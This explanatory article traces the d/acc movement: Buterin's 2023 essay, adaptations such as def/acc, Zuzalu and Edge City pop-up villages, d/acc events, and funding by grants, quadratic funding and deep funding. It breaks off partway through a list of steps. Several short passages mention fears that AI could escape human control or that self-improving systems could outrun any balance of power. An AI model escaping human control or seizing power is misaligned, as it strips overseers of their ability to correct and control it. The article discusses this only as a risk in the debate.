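# The d/acc movement beyond Vitalik Buterin: events, projects, funders and critics

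## What d/acc means and who adopted the label

d/acc is a position in the debate over how fast technology should advance and who should control it. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, and to put less effort into technologies that help attackers or concentrate control. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, coined the term in an essay of November 2023. Other people have since used it for conferences, funding programmes, start-ups and a podcast, sometimes in Buterin's sense and sometimes in one of their own.

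The essay was part of a debate that autumn about how fast technology should advance. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and praised markets as the means of building it. An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers with the similar message that technology, above all AI, should advance as fast as possible. Its best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". Their opponents feared that AI would escape human control and wanted to slow it down. Fortune (2023) presented Buterin's 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen.

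*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) shares much of the manifesto's enthusiasm but rejects the idea that pursuing profit will lead people to build the right things. Buterin attributes the ozone layer's recovery to the Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed on, and the improvement in solar panels to decades of worry about the climate, which pushed engineers, companies and governments to work on them. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained the picture at the top of the essay. It shows a traveller with a bear behind him and a fork in the road ahead, with a bright castle at the end of one branch and a dark one at the end of the other. The traveller will die if he stands still or takes the wrong branch.

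### Defence, and why Buterin tied it to decentralization

The "d" in d/acc has four main meanings. "Defensive" describes the technologies to build, and "differential" describes the method, which is to advance some technologies ahead of others instead of accelerating everything. "Decentralized" and "democratic" add the condition that protection must not depend on giving more power to a central authority.

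The idea of differential technological development is older than d/acc. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and defines it as holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that make people safer. Buterin told readers from the effective altruism movement, where the idea had circulated, that d/acc was a re-branding of the idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

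To sort technologies, Buterin used the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy a technology makes it to attack compared with how easy it makes it to defend. "Attack" is broad here and covers anything done against other people's interests that they feel they must react to. He divided defence into four fields:

- **Physical.** Buterin expected most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, not from blast and radiation. Tools that let people live without long supply chains would therefore save many lives, and an aggressor could do little with them.
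- **Biological.** Air filters reduce the spread of airborne diseases, including new ones, and nobody has to enforce a mandate for them to work.
- **Cyber.** A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. The holder of a digital passport could show that they are a citizen of a country without showing which citizen, so a website could keep out bots and still not learn who its users are.
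- **Information.** Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter (now X), gives prominence to notes that users across the political spectrum approve, and not to the most popular ones.

The last two fields differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that a thief who empties a digital wallet is in the wrong, but a misleading post usually has defenders.

The cyber example has held up worst. Cryptography protects people only while its underlying mathematics holds. Halvorsen (2026) reported in *Buterin* in December 2026 that the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of Ethereum's development, now calls BN254 insecure. BN254 is a mathematical curve that underlies many zero-knowledge proofs on Ethereum. The foundation told users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service, to withdraw.

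Buterin granted that some technologies would be hard to classify, and that he was stretching the word "defence" to include tools that mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thought the problem was more fundamental. States with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive. A group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, but that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Most technologies have both offensive and defensive uses, so they often can't be classified by looking at the technology alone.

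One of Buterin's two reasons for tying defence to decentralized politics is historical. Switzerland gives its cantons much power and has survived among stronger neighbours partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Terrain also helped the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, keep their independence, whereas the open Eurasian steppe produced no such societies. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

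His other reason came from an experiment at Gitcoin, a platform he had advised that funds open-source projects. Buterin proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding as well as to raise it, and many people hated the result. He concluded that groups without a central authority are bad at punishing harm, which is why even democratic organisations tend to leave that job to a small board. Defensive technology reduces the need for punishment. Faster vaccines, for instance, leave less reason to pursue people who spread a disease.

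The second argument seems stronger. A few favourable landscapes are weak evidence that easy defence produces freedom, and castles are a counterexample, since they made defence easy for lords but freed no one else. Buterin evidently saw this, because his follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025) asked for defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, not that of feudal castles. It matters who holds the defences, so decentralization has to be a separate demand.

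### Dropping one element at a time

The 2025 essay also contains a test for telling d/acc from its neighbours: remove one of its elements and see which position is left.

Without "defensive", d/acc is e/acc with power spread among many people. Buterin allowed that this might prevent a worldwide dictatorship by any one group. But if attacking stays easier than defending, a catastrophe can happen at any time, or someone can pose as a protector and hold power permanently. Spreading AI among many people also doesn't help if humans as a whole lose power to AI systems.

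Without "decentralized and democratic", d/acc would mean safety through central control. In the extreme case, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. A much milder case is closed-source norms that shield biotechnology from public scrutiny. Buterin objects that the danger often comes from the centre. He cites Covid, when the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge airborne spread, and which government-funded research may have started. The second claim remains unproven, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He has weaker evidence that the public shares his distrust of central control. In nine polls on social media, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly over it, but Nielsen pointed out that Buterin's followers tend to be people already looking for alternatives to state-run currency.

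Dropping "acceleration" from d/acc leaves a programme of slowing technology down or shrinking the economy. Buterin objected that delay holds back the great good that technology and growth do, and that restraint is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. He conceded that restraint has worked in some cases, mainly citing nuclear non-proliferation. Nielsen had already given a longer list, including asbestos, DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and observed that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies even when large industries profit from them. The second objection is therefore strong against slowing all technology but much weaker against restricting one technology that inspectors can identify and police.

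### Who took up the label, and what they changed

Buterin made the label easy to adopt. Near the end of his 2023 essay, he lists eight groups, from e/accs and effective altruists to libertarians and public health advocates, and explains to each how d/acc fits what it already believes. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suspected that the essay was the only text that both Andreessen and an account devoted to warning that AI will kill everyone had reposted approvingly. Groups this different were likely to drop parts of the definition when they used the label.

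Decentralization was the first part of d/acc to be dropped. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Matt Clifford (2024) announced a programme in May 2024 for founders at Entrepreneurs First, the start-up investor he co-founded. He defined def/acc, or defensive acceleration, as building technology to protect people from the biggest threats, "everything from pandemics and cybercrime to powerful AI and nuclear war". In his terms, a society can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous capability, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences, and def/acc takes the second course. Clifford recommended Buterin's essay and quoted its passage on choosing the direction of technology, but left out its argument about power. His definition does not require defences to be decentralized, open-source or under democratic control. One of his questions for founders is what tools governments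 will need against terrorists, and he mentions missile defence with approval.

By Buterin's test, this puts def/acc near the second rival position, though it would be unfair to call Clifford an advocate of central control. He asks how technology might preserve human agency but doesn't otherwise say who should control defensive technology. As a result, a company selling closed surveillance software to a ministry could qualify as def/acc but would fail as d/acc.

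In 2025, Buterin complained that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE", and that a larger, more moderate group is keen on decentralized AI but pays too little attention to defence. The movement's organisers had helped to blur the distinction between decentralized AI and defence. At d/acc Discovery Day, held in November 2024 during the Ethereum conference Devcon, the programme entry for Buterin's talk, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), listed decentralized AI among the defensive technologies, alongside biological defence and physical resilience. Devcon also listed a ten-minute talk, *Open + Decentralized AI*, under the same heading. When Buterin described the day two months later, he named biological, physical, cyber and information defence plus neurotechnology, but not decentralized AI.

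Other adopters kept the whole definition but changed its emphasis. Hunter and Sam, the hosts of "In The Clouds", call it the first d/acc podcast and started it partly to work out where their own start-up, Tiny Cloud, fits in. In the opening episode, *d/acc One Year Later*, they go through Buterin's three-way test and accept all of it, but they keep returning to human agency, meaning people's ability to shape their own lives once AI surpasses them. The show's list of topics ranges from digital sovereignty to brain-computer interfaces but does not include disease, the field where Buterin gave his most concrete examples.

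The d/acc research group, the reading group behind "critical d/acc", treats the idea as a subject for philosophy. Its *Introduction* says that members take apart the categories of d/acc because they believe open criticism will strengthen its core. They have already found one disagreement with Buterin, who closed his essay by calling humans "the brightest star". In the group's *Note about this project's genesis*, the founder values the creation of novelty for its own sake and sees no strong moral line between life that reproduces biologically and information that reproduces by other means. That view makes it unclear whom d/acc's defences should protect.

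Later adopters have come mostly from the Ethereum community. The *D/acc Community Hub Proposal*, for a programme of meetups, demonstrations and art in Buenos Aires, repeats Buterin's full definition. human.tech's *What is d/acc* lists "defensive, decentralized, or differential" but omits "democratic". Its model technology is encryption, which governments once classed as a weapon and which now protects every bank transfer. In March 2026 a speaker at the Ethereum conference EthCC proposed a Swiss "d/combinator" for d/acc teams. The plan in *building a d/combinator* (1sla.eth, 2026) combines privacy-first cohorts with temporary villages, so "defence" comes to mean mainly privacy. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, written for Gitcoin, Kevin Owocki (2026) accepted the philosophy as it stood and argued that it now needed mapping, vetting and money.

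### People and projects that others call d/acc

Accounts of d/acc often mention Nielsen alongside Buterin, and Clifford recommended the two together, but Nielsen did not join the movement. In notes from November 2023, he praised Buterin's essay for managing tensions where e/acc and AI pessimism each offer one simple answer. A day later he added that d/acc needed "some creative extension" before he would embrace it. He worried mainly about what he calls recipes for ruin, which are technologies that are trivial to make, able to destroy civilization and impossible to govern once people know about them. He wrote that d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist, but that if some do, better defences are only a good start, because the only protection is not to discover them.

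Nielsen's further doubt was that markets would supply enough safety, since it is a public good, which benefits many people but is hard to charge them for. The makers of the Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin had not said how markets should change, and Clifford's bet that founders can build profitable companies out of defence faces the same problem. Nielsen also doubted that open-source software spreads power very far, because hardly anyone has the skill or the time to modify something like an open-source browser, even though anyone may.

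His later work comes close to d/acc in substance. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) argues that societies control fire through building materials, codes and detectors rather than by making matches safe, and that they should secure the world against engineered viruses in a similar way. He wants monitoring systems designed to protect people's rights without relying on a trusted authority, and he looks to cryptography for ways to build them. His own terms for these ideas are "the supply of safety" and "external alignment".

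The *d/acc Market Map*, which Gitcoin published in February 2026, applies the label from outside on a larger scale. It aims to show where defensive acceleration already exists in working systems, so a project's inclusion reflects the mapmakers' judgement, not necessarily how its builders see themselves. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, uses the term more broadly. It describes certain optimists as imagining a "multipolar d/acc world", in which defensive technology and a balance of power keep something like a normal economy running after very powerful AI arrives. Buterin had doubted in 2023 that such a balance would last. He wrote that once AI systems can improve themselves, the strongest may pull ahead very quickly, and nothing could then restore the balance.

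## Zuzalu, its offshoots and the d/acc events

d/acc spread partly through gatherings, and the best known of them took place before the label existed. Zuzalu, a temporary community on the coast of Montenegro, ran from 25 March to 25 May 2023. Buterin published the essay that named d/acc six months after it closed. Zuzalu's residents had come to talk about cryptography, longer lives and new kinds of city, and what d/acc took from them was mainly a format and a set of contacts.

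### Two months in Montenegro

In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) describes the design, two hundred people for two months, as a midpoint between the hacker houses and conferences that programmers already had. Hacker houses can last for months or years but usually hold only ten or twenty people. Conferences hold thousands but last a week, which is enough time to meet people but not to get to know them well.

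Four organizers started work in January 2023 and chose a resort. They asked about a dozen people to invite others, and shared an application form with groups of Ethereum developers, longevity and biotech researchers, and European rationalists, who belong to a largely online movement devoted to clearer reasoning. *Zuzalu Is 2 Months in Montenegro With Crypto Elites, Cold Plunges* (Nijkerk, 2023) called the gathering invite-only. That is slightly too strong, because people could also apply, but an outsider would have had trouble finding the form.

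Buterin paid for much of Zuzalu. Kaitlyn Tiffany, who visited for The Atlantic, wrote that he had covered the cost "to some extent" (*Meet Me in the Eternal City*, 2024). An interviewer in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview* said he had covered it "in substantial part". The organizers got a low price on an expensive resort by renting a hundred apartments at once in the off-season, and subsidies brought in many people who weren't rich. Buterin's essay gives a food budget of $15 per person per day but not the rent or his own contribution.

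The organizers' invitation to Zuzalu (2023) compared the plan to a campus with a tenth of the usual course load. The organizers provided a healthy breakfast, a meeting room with good audio-visual equipment and a web page where any resident could book the room. Residents started a daily plunge into the cold sea, cooked in groups and ran their own series of talks. One series covered "network states", the investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea that an online community could buy land, settle it and eventually win diplomatic recognition. AI was another topic, and Buterin later used a chart from Zuzalu to show how far people disagree about AI timelines.

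### Vitalia and Edge City

Zuzalu's guests soon copied the format, though not always for purposes close to d/acc. Vitalia ran for two months on an island off Honduras, in Próspera, a settlement where companies already offered experimental gene therapy. Sebastian Brunemeier, a biotech investor who had been at Zuzalu, supported it as a first step towards a community outside American medical regulation and taxes. According to *Vitalia*, a report on the longevity site lifespan.io, the organizers used a series of conferences to attract residents, as Zuzalu had, and rented out rooms from $1,000 a month.

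Edge City has a closer connection to d/acc. Its co-founder Janine Leger had helped build Zuzalu, and she was among those who reviewed Buterin's 2025 essay on d/acc before he published it. She and the start-up investor Timour Kosters founded Edge City to run month-long "popup villages". The directory profile *Edge City* counts seven villages and more than 11,000 participants by 2025. Zuegel's *On the Edge of Esmeralda* reports that one of them, Edge Esmeralda in California, drew about 1,300 people in June 2024, including 80 children. Few families had gone to Zuzalu, and those that did stayed only a few days.

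Edge City Lanna was the village that put d/acc on its programme. Edge City (2024) held it in Chiang Mai, Thailand, from 10 October to 10 November 2024. A local host expected 300 to 600 people for the month, and Chiang Mai Citylife's *Hundreds of tech experts arrive for a month long Edge City Lanna* reported that the Ethereum Foundation was funding it. Participants could come for one themed week or stay throughout. Some joined "residencies", groups of 10 to 50 people living and working on one subject.

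d/acc had to share the last week with everyday uses of crypto, the design of protocols, and rollups, which are systems that process Ethereum transactions in batches away from the main chain. Edge City's *Programming Preview* listed Buterin, the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake and the writer Venkatesh Rao among that week's speakers and organizers. The timing suited people on their way to Devcon, which opened in Bangkok days later. By then the format had become so popular that Protocolized's *Protocol Worlds II* counted twelve pop-up cities in Chiang Mai at once.

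### The d/acc days

Buterin called d/acc Discovery Day, held on 14 November 2024, the first significant d/acc event. It was much shorter than Zuzalu and easier to join, lasting one day in a side room at Devcon and open to anyone with a conference ticket. Buterin organized it with Vincent Weisser and two others whom Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* identifies only as Tim and Juan. The themes followed Buterin's four fields of defence, with neurotechnology, longevity and decentralized AI added. The announced speakers included Jay Baxter of Community Notes, Juan Benet of the software company Protocol Labs, Emad Mostaque of Schelling AI and Shayne Coplan of the prediction market Polymarket.

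The day ended with a 31-minute discussion between Buterin and the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado, recorded as Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Hanson is known for his work on prediction markets, which Buterin counts among the tools of d/acc.

Buterin was pleased with how the fields mixed at Discovery Day. He wrote that he had sat through long operas at school out of duty, but that people at the event seemed to enjoy hearing about work far from their own. He took that alone as evidence that the idea was valuable. It is good evidence that the d/acc label can bring together people who wouldn't otherwise meet. But the organizers had also hoped for "actionable outcomes and potential projects", and enjoyment is weak evidence of those.

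The next d/acc day took place at the University of California, Berkeley, on 13 March 2025. A university centre for decentralized AI and blockchains co-hosted it. Most speakers had ten minutes. The agenda in cryptoevents.global's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025) includes indoor air, vaccines, Community Notes, chip design, humanoid robots and whole brain emulation (reproducing a brain in software).

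*the d/acc conference was great*, a report by a participant, Sinclair Chen, almost certainly describes this day. Chen places the conference about a year after Buterin coined the term, which fits Bangkok better, but also mentions plans for another event on Saturday 15 March, and the talks and displays match the Berkeley programme. In the lobby Chen saw a machine that detects Covid in the air and used a beam microscope to etch valleys into a microchip. Chen was most impressed by the talk from Openwater, which makes an open-source device that images the brain with infrared light and ultrasound. According to Chen's account of the talk, the company said it had treated cancer in mice and depression in twenty people, which is a very small number of patients.

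Two more d/acc days followed that year. In Singapore on 30 September, d/acc Day (2025) gave much of its programme to local speakers, including staff of the government's technology agency, a Panasonic researcher working on deepfakes and the founder of an urban farming business. In Buenos Aires on 19 November, during the Ethereum conference Devconnect, d/acc Day (2025) spent most of the morning on secure hardware and was advertised as letting visitors handle some of the tools. Buterin moderated a panel on why building hardware in the open is difficult. Openwater spoke at all three d/acc days of 2025, and several other speakers appeared at two.

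Buterin's presence seems to matter a lot. Others planned a *d/acc unconference @ Frontier Tower* in San Francisco for 31 July 2025, but called it off that day and promised a new date. Public listings for 2026 contain few d/acc events. Devcon returned in November, in Mumbai. Devcon (2026) chose 14 community hubs from 32 proposals, and none of the 14 had d/acc in its name. Privacy, security, prediction markets and decentralized science each got a hub, as did the founders of Zuzalu-style communities, so much of the subject matter was still covered under other names. A *d/acc Salon* held before the conference, to turn the philosophy into priorities for India, had 24 people signed up.

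AI safety researchers have also used the d/acc label for their own meeting. Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, announced a *D/acc AI Security Salon* on LessWrong. Their premise was that AI helps both attackers and defenders of computer systems and so makes the offence-defence balance harder to predict. They planned short talks by Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, Sella Nevo of RAND, Adam Gleave of FAR AI and Caleb Parikh of the Long Term Future Fund, followed by small-group discussions. They most wanted to protect the AI systems themselves, and, as in Clifford's def/acc, the defences didn't have to be decentralized. Duettmann also spoke at Berkeley, so the two groups overlap.

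### What people tried out

Buterin concludes from Zuzalu that a community of enthusiasts is a good place to test new technology. If he is right, crypto gatherings could give defensive tools the first users they often struggle to find.

His best example is Zupass, which the research group 0xPARC built for Zuzalu. It used zero-knowledge proofs to let residents sign in to other applications, such as a polling tool, without revealing who they were. Buterin says that Zupass began as clunky hackathon software and that two months of daily complaints made it easier to use than many blockchain applications that were years old. Other experiments made less progress. Few people paid in cryptocurrency, and nobody even considered running Zuzalu as a DAO, an organization whose members govern it through rules on a blockchain.

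At Lanna the main privacy experiment was Cursive, an app for finding out what you have in common with someone without revealing everything about yourself. It worked in three steps:

1. Each participant wore a wristband with a chip. When two people met, they tapped wristbands with a phone, and the app stored a digital signature as proof of the meeting.
2. The app compared their lists of interests by private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries that appear on both lists. If one person listed chess and hiking and the other hiking and opera, both would learn about hiking and nothing else.
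3. The app displayed each user's contacts as a "flower garden" that only grew when they met someone new.

Cursive's designers also wanted to add "narrowcasting", which would let a user signal that they were hiring, or free for a walk, and would identify them, with their consent, only to people with a matching interest. A "super connector" who had met two people with overlapping goals could introduce them. Edge Talks' *Cursive Connections*, a summary of a presentation at Lanna, describes matching on fixed traits as working and matching for jobs and activities as planned, and lists adoption as a main challenge. Cursive's founders, Andrew Lu and Vivek Bhupatiraju, told the podcast Zero Knowledge that they had been testing small applications at live events since late 2023. It is unclear how many people at Lanna kept using the app after the first few taps, or met anyone useful through it.

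Zupass and Cursive support a narrower claim than Buterin's. Enthusiasts who live together are good at finding faults in software, and they will tolerate an early version long enough for its makers to fix it. But they are a poor test of defence, because none of them is attacking the software. A website that uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep out bots has to work against people determined to get in. Zuzalu's organizers had chosen every resident, which solved most of that problem beforehand.

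Biological defence was tested even less. Makers of air monitors and pathogen detectors gave talks and set up tables at the d/acc days, but these demonstrations didn't test whether the devices prevent illness. A few hundred people sharing meals and meeting rooms for weeks would suit an experiment in which some buildings had air filters and others didn't. Neither Buterin's account of Zuzalu nor Edge City's programme for Lanna mentions such an experiment.

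A San Francisco hackathon held the same week as the Berkeley event drew more than 150 entrants and offered over $40,000 in prizes. According to Devfolio's *ETHSF 2025* (2025), the winner of its d/acc track was Swiish Money, which lets people send cryptocurrency to a passport number even if the recipient has no digital wallet. This fits d/acc even more loosely. It may well be useful, but it's hard to say what it defends anyone against. Edge Esmeralda's 2025 village also offered its residents as testers, and the projects Edge Esmeralda (2025) describes include card games, storytelling AI and payment systems.

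### Criticism of pop-up cities

Tiffany's objection to Zuzalu is political. During her visit she heard the entrepreneur Titus Gebel propose "free private cities", where residents are customers and an operator with a small board makes every important decision. Dryden Brown, who runs a company planning a new city on the Mediterranean, spoke of attracting people with a high IQ. Tiffany connects these plans to a long line of libertarian schemes for leaving democracy, and writes that their backers want "a future that belongs to them alone". Residents of a network state who dislike its rules may have no vote and can only leave.

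This is awkward for a movement with "democratic" in its name. In Buterin's defence, Tiffany came on the days set aside for network states, and Buterin writes that Zuzalu deliberately avoided centring any one vision, including Srinivasan's. He also acknowledged at a network state conference in September 2024 that pop-up cities had yet to solve the problems of governance and membership, Coinlive (2024) reported. Who belongs to a community and how its members make decisions largely determine whether it is democratic.

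Others objected to the guest list. *Welcome to Zuzalu, the pop-up city inhabited by billionaires* (2023), a news agency report in The Star, described the guests as "hand-picked" and raised the question of whether Zuzalu was another case of the elite's obsession with eternal youth. Buterin partly agreed, writing that subsidies had widened the range of incomes but that the guests were "still quite elite in terms of their social connections", and that roughly a third were already digital nomads.

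Edge City has made some effort to be more open. It offered Thai citizens tickets to Lanna and raised money for victims of flooding in Chiang Mai, and in 2025 it paid all the costs of seven fellows aged 18 to 25. But it vetted people for Lanna. John Ho, the local host, told Chiang Mai Citylife that the aim was to admit those able to contribute, though there might be ways for others to take part.

Participants and organisers have also asked what lasts after a pop-up city ends. Buterin expected "Zuzaluism" to stay fairly niche because very few people relocate for an idea, noting that less than one per cent of Russians had left even after the invasion of Ukraine. He suggested universities and monasteries as more realistic models than new countries, though both stay in one place for centuries and a pop-up city lasts only a month or two. At Lanna, participants put the "cooling-off period" after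 such events on the agenda of an Edge City session. Before Devcon 2026, ten people attended a *Cosmolocal Road to Ethereum's Devcon India* discussion about how to avoid gatherings that "feel disconnected from local realities once they are over".

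## Who pays for d/acc projects and how the money is shared out

Many d/acc projects face the problem Nielsen raised, that markets supply too little safety. Openness makes it worse, because developers have little to charge for when nobody controls the software. Buterin acknowledged in 2025 that minimizing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". He noted that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and anti-ageing medicine, are proprietary.

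Ethereum has this problem with its own software. Everyone on the network depends on the core developers' work, but nobody has to pay for it. In *ETH Needs $30M For Core Developers*, Mathew (2026) reported that Trent Van Epps, formerly of the Ethereum Foundation, had warned of a structural funding shortfall of $20 million.

Some defences are easier to sell because the customer gets most of the benefit. Refute, a British company, helps organisations deal with disinformation aimed at them. Venture investors and NSSIF, a British state fund for national security technology, invested £5 million in it, according to NSSIF's *Refute raises £5 million seed round to advance AI‑powered counter‑disinformation capabilities*. Open tools that protect everyone have relied more on donations, above all Buterin's.

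### Buterin's gifts

Buterin's biosecurity fund, Balvi, exists because of a marketing stunt. In early 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency, sent Buterin half of all the tokens. According to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*, he destroyed 90% of his holding, then worth more than $6 billion. He gave tokens from the rest to CryptoRelief, a fund that the blockchain entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had started in response to India's second wave of Covid.

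Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* values that gift at $1 billion. CryptoRelief reportedly sold over $400 million of the tokens for health projects and, according to CoinGape, returned $100 million to Buterin in early 2022. He set up Balvi to spend it on riskier research into vaccines, air filtration and testing. The next year CryptoRelief put $90 million towards a second $100 million programme, whose aims included better ventilation and ultraviolet light to kill airborne germs. Buterin said recipients would have to open-source as much of their research as was viable.

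Balvi is nearly two years older than the term d/acc, so it shows what Buterin wanted to fund before he had a name for it, but isn't evidence that the name attracts money. Its size is uncertain. Gitcoin's *d/acc Market Map* first gives a combined figure of over $400 million for Balvi and Kanro, another of Buterin's funds, and later gives the same figure for Balvi alone. The two transfers from CryptoRelief total $190 million, so the figure is more likely to cover both funds.

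Buterin has since funded d/acc by name. In March 2026 the crypto news site BitcoinHaber reported that he had dedicated about $40 million to open-source defensive technologies such as air filtration and secure hardware. The report concerned his disagreement with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Buterin objected that political action backed by large pools of money often produces fragile or overbearing policies, and offered d/acc as the alternative. According to *Vitalik Buterin* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he had given the institute $665 million in May 2021, more than sixteen times what he has reportedly set aside for defensive technologies.

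Much of the money for defences like these comes from other philanthropists, who don't use the d/acc label. In February 2025 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, awarded $3.43 million to SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater. Wastewater monitoring also features in Buterin's imagined city of 2042, where it has helped to stop two pandemics. Good Ventures also funded a University of Pretoria study of far-UVC, a germ-killing ultraviolet light.

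### The def/acc cohort and its successors

Entrepreneurs First ran Clifford's def/acc cohort on the premise that founders could make defence profitable. The programme accepted individuals, most without a company yet, and paid them a stipend for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and an idea. In return, Entrepreneurs First got an option to invest $250,000 at the end.

According to Clifford's announcement, that sum came in two halves. The first $125,000 bought 8% of the company, valuing it at about $1.56 million. The second $125,000 was a SAFE, an agreement that turns into shares when the company next raises money. It carried a "most favoured nation" clause, which entitles the investor to terms as good as those of any later SAFE. Founders then got 12 more weeks of help preparing for their first large funding round. Clifford also considered a few teams that were already building, and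 offered them the investment at the start.

The deadline for joining was 2 September 2024. Clifford promised to advise every funded team himself and recruited three people to help: Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google; Kate Bingham, who had chaired the UK Vaccine Taskforce; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. 80,000 Hours advertised the programme at the start of its interview with Buterin, and Entrepreneurs First extended the deadline for listeners.

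Microsoft added up to $350,000 in credits for its Azure cloud service and became the cohort's exclusive cloud partner. If that amount was for each company, the credits were worth more than the cash. Depending on one cloud company would fit poorly with d/acc's emphasis on decentralization, which Clifford's version had never required.

Clifford confirms on his website that he ran the programme in 2024 but doesn't name its companies, so it is hard to judge whether the programme succeeded. The successes he lists are those of Entrepreneurs First as a whole. One of them, the privacy company Aztec, also appears on Gitcoin's map, so Entrepreneurs First has backed technology that others count as d/acc.

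The def/acc label stayed in use after the cohort ended. In November 2025 BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, ran def/acc hackathons with partners in several cities. Trajectory Labs' *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* invited people in Toronto to build tools against AI-enabled biological and cyber threats, and borrowed Clifford's image of the spear and the shield. The prizes were $10,000 in total, plus a paid trip to BlueDot's incubator week in London for the most promising projects. According to BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025), 156 people attended the San Francisco event, and Halcyon Futures, which backs AI security projects, sponsored it. These sums are much smaller than Balvi's, and they pay for prototypes that a team can build in a weekend.

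### Quadratic funding

Balvi and Entrepreneurs First both leave the choice of projects to a few people. Buterin wants a method that doesn't, because he accepts the criticism that public funding can give an elite too much control. In 2019 he published a paper with Zoe Hitzig and Glen Weyl on what is now called quadratic funding. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, over $20 million had gone to open-source software through this method by August 2022, mostly through Gitcoin. By February 2026 Gitcoin's own total was over $60 million. Much of that went to software that has little to do with defence.

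In a quadratic funding round, the public gives to projects and a pool of money from larger sponsors tops up the gifts. To find a project's total, the organizers take the square root of each gift, add the roots together and square the sum:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the gifts of n donors. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and squaring that gives a total of $10,000. The donors supply $100 of it and the match supplies $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the total is $100, so there is no match.

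Multiplying out the square shows why. The match is the sum, over every pair of donors, of twice the square root of the product of their gifts. If a hundred donors give $1 each, they form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2 to the match. A project with only one donor gets no match because there are no pairs.

The formula is meant to correct for donors to a public good ignoring its benefits to everyone else. Suppose each of 100 people gains one cent from every dollar that a project spends. The group breaks even on that dollar, but no one would give a dollar to get back a cent. Under quadratic funding, when all 100 have given $1, a small extra gift from any of them raises the project's total by 100 times its size. The donor's own gain then equals the cost of the gift, so giving breaks even for the individual exactly when it does for the group.

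This works only if the sponsors can pay every match in full. They rarely can, so organizers usually shrink all the matches by the same proportion to fit the pool. Suppose three projects each collect $100 and share a pool of $4,100. The full matches would total $12,300, so each project gets a third of its match. The last column shows what happens if project C's only donor opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each.

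| Project | Gifts | Full match | Match from the pool | Match after the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 gifts of $1 | $9,900 | $3,300 | $1,828 |
| B | 25 gifts of $4 | $2,400 | $800 | $443 |
| C | 1 gift of $100 | $0 | $0 | $1,828 |

A donor who also runs project C gets the $100 back plus $1,828 at the expense of A and B. Gitcoin therefore needs to know that its donors are different people. Gitcoin Passport lets users collect evidence of this from several sources without relying on one central authority. Such checks catch one person posing as 100, but not a project that gives 100 real people a dollar each to donate. The market map also lists MACI, a voting system that addresses bribery by making it impossible for voters to prove how they voted, so a briber can't tell whether the bribe worked.

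Quadratic funding has problems even when donors are honest. Buterin concedes that it easily becomes a popularity contest, in which projects spend much of their effort campaigning. Applications that people see every day do well, while the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. Defences against rare disasters probably suffer in the same way, since few people notice when a pandemic is prevented.

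Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, tried to avoid this by having a smaller group of experts reward projects for what they had already achieved. It has distributed over 60 million of its own tokens in seven rounds. Buterin writes that campaigning matters less there, but friendship with the experts matters more.

### Deep funding

Deep funding is Buterin's attempt to pay for background work without relying on a popularity contest or a powerful committee. It is based on the observation that people are bad at judging value on a large scale. In a famous study, people offered roughly $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. People would probably do no better at estimating what a piece of software is worth to humanity. It is easier to judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much.

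The method has five steps:

1. The organizers draw a "dependency graph", a network that shows which projects each project relied on. A messaging app might rely on an encryption library, which in turn relies on a library for arithmetic with very large numbers.
2. Anyone can enter an AI model that estimates the share of credit for every link in the graph.
3. Human jurors each judge a small random sample of comparisons. They have few to answer, so they can think about each one for a long time.
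4. The organizers combine the models, choosing the weights that best fit the jurors' answers.
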